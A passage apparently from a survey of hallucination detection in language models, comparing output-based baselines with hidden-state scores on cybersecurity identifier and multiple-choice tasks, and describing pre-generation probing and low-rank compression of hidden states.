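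In the open-ended task, the models had to give the catalogue identifier of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as right. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, and the last column shows the gain divided by the baseline's distance from a perfect score of 1.

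| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 17% |

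In multiple choice, the gain is about 10 times as large for Llama and 17 times as large for Qwen, but the share of the remaining gap that it closes is similar in all four rows. The gains seem to differ mainly because the baselines leave different amounts of room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifier alone had an AUROC of 0.9826, perhaps because the same invented identifiers could appear in both training and test data.

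Li and colleagues raised the gain from 0.0016 to 0.0043 by changing how they read the hidden states. They turned each of Qwen's identifiers into a statement that the identifier exists, then ran the model on that statement.

A weak baseline can also make hidden states look more useful. When the multiple-choice baseline for Llama included only the text of the chosen option, not the full response, the gain from adding hidden states was 0.0596 instead of 0.0387. Anyone testing a similarity score should therefore add it to the best available output-based score and report the results with and without it.

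### Scoring the prompt before the answer

Rejecting a question before the model answers it saves computation, but the prompt states contain less information than the answer states. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) measured this loss with classifiers trained on five models. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and trained the classifier to predict the share that were wrong. If four of the ten answers are wrong, the target is 0.4, whereas a single answer would give a target of 0 or 1.

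Like AP-OOD, the classifier learns which tokens to emphasize. On SQuAD, where the answers are short, the best score computed before generation had an AUROC 0.005 to 0.108 lower than the best score computed afterwards. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the gap reached 0.139. Both kinds of score need labelled answers, so the results don't show how well a distance between prompts would work without labels.

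### Autoencoders for language-model states

Autoencoder scores for general-purpose models are much less common than Mahalanobis scores. The score of Suresh and colleagues and RAGLens, which Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe, both use sparse autoencoders trained on hidden states, but RAGLens identifies units whose activity correlates with unfaithful answers.

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) uses a related form of compression. It first summarizes each hidden-state component over the answer's tokens, for example by its highest value, which gives a table with one row per layer and one column per component. If H is this table, the compressed version is

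$$Z = A^T H B$$

where A combines the layers and B combines the components. A table of 32 layers and 4,096 components has 131,072 entries, but reducing it to 4 rows and 32 columns leaves only 128. The method learns A and B from unlabelled answers, much as an autoencoder learns its bottleneck. It then trains a classifier on the compressed values with labelled answers, so it uses what the compression preserves, whereas Niehues and Pham's score uses what the autoencoder fails to reproduce.
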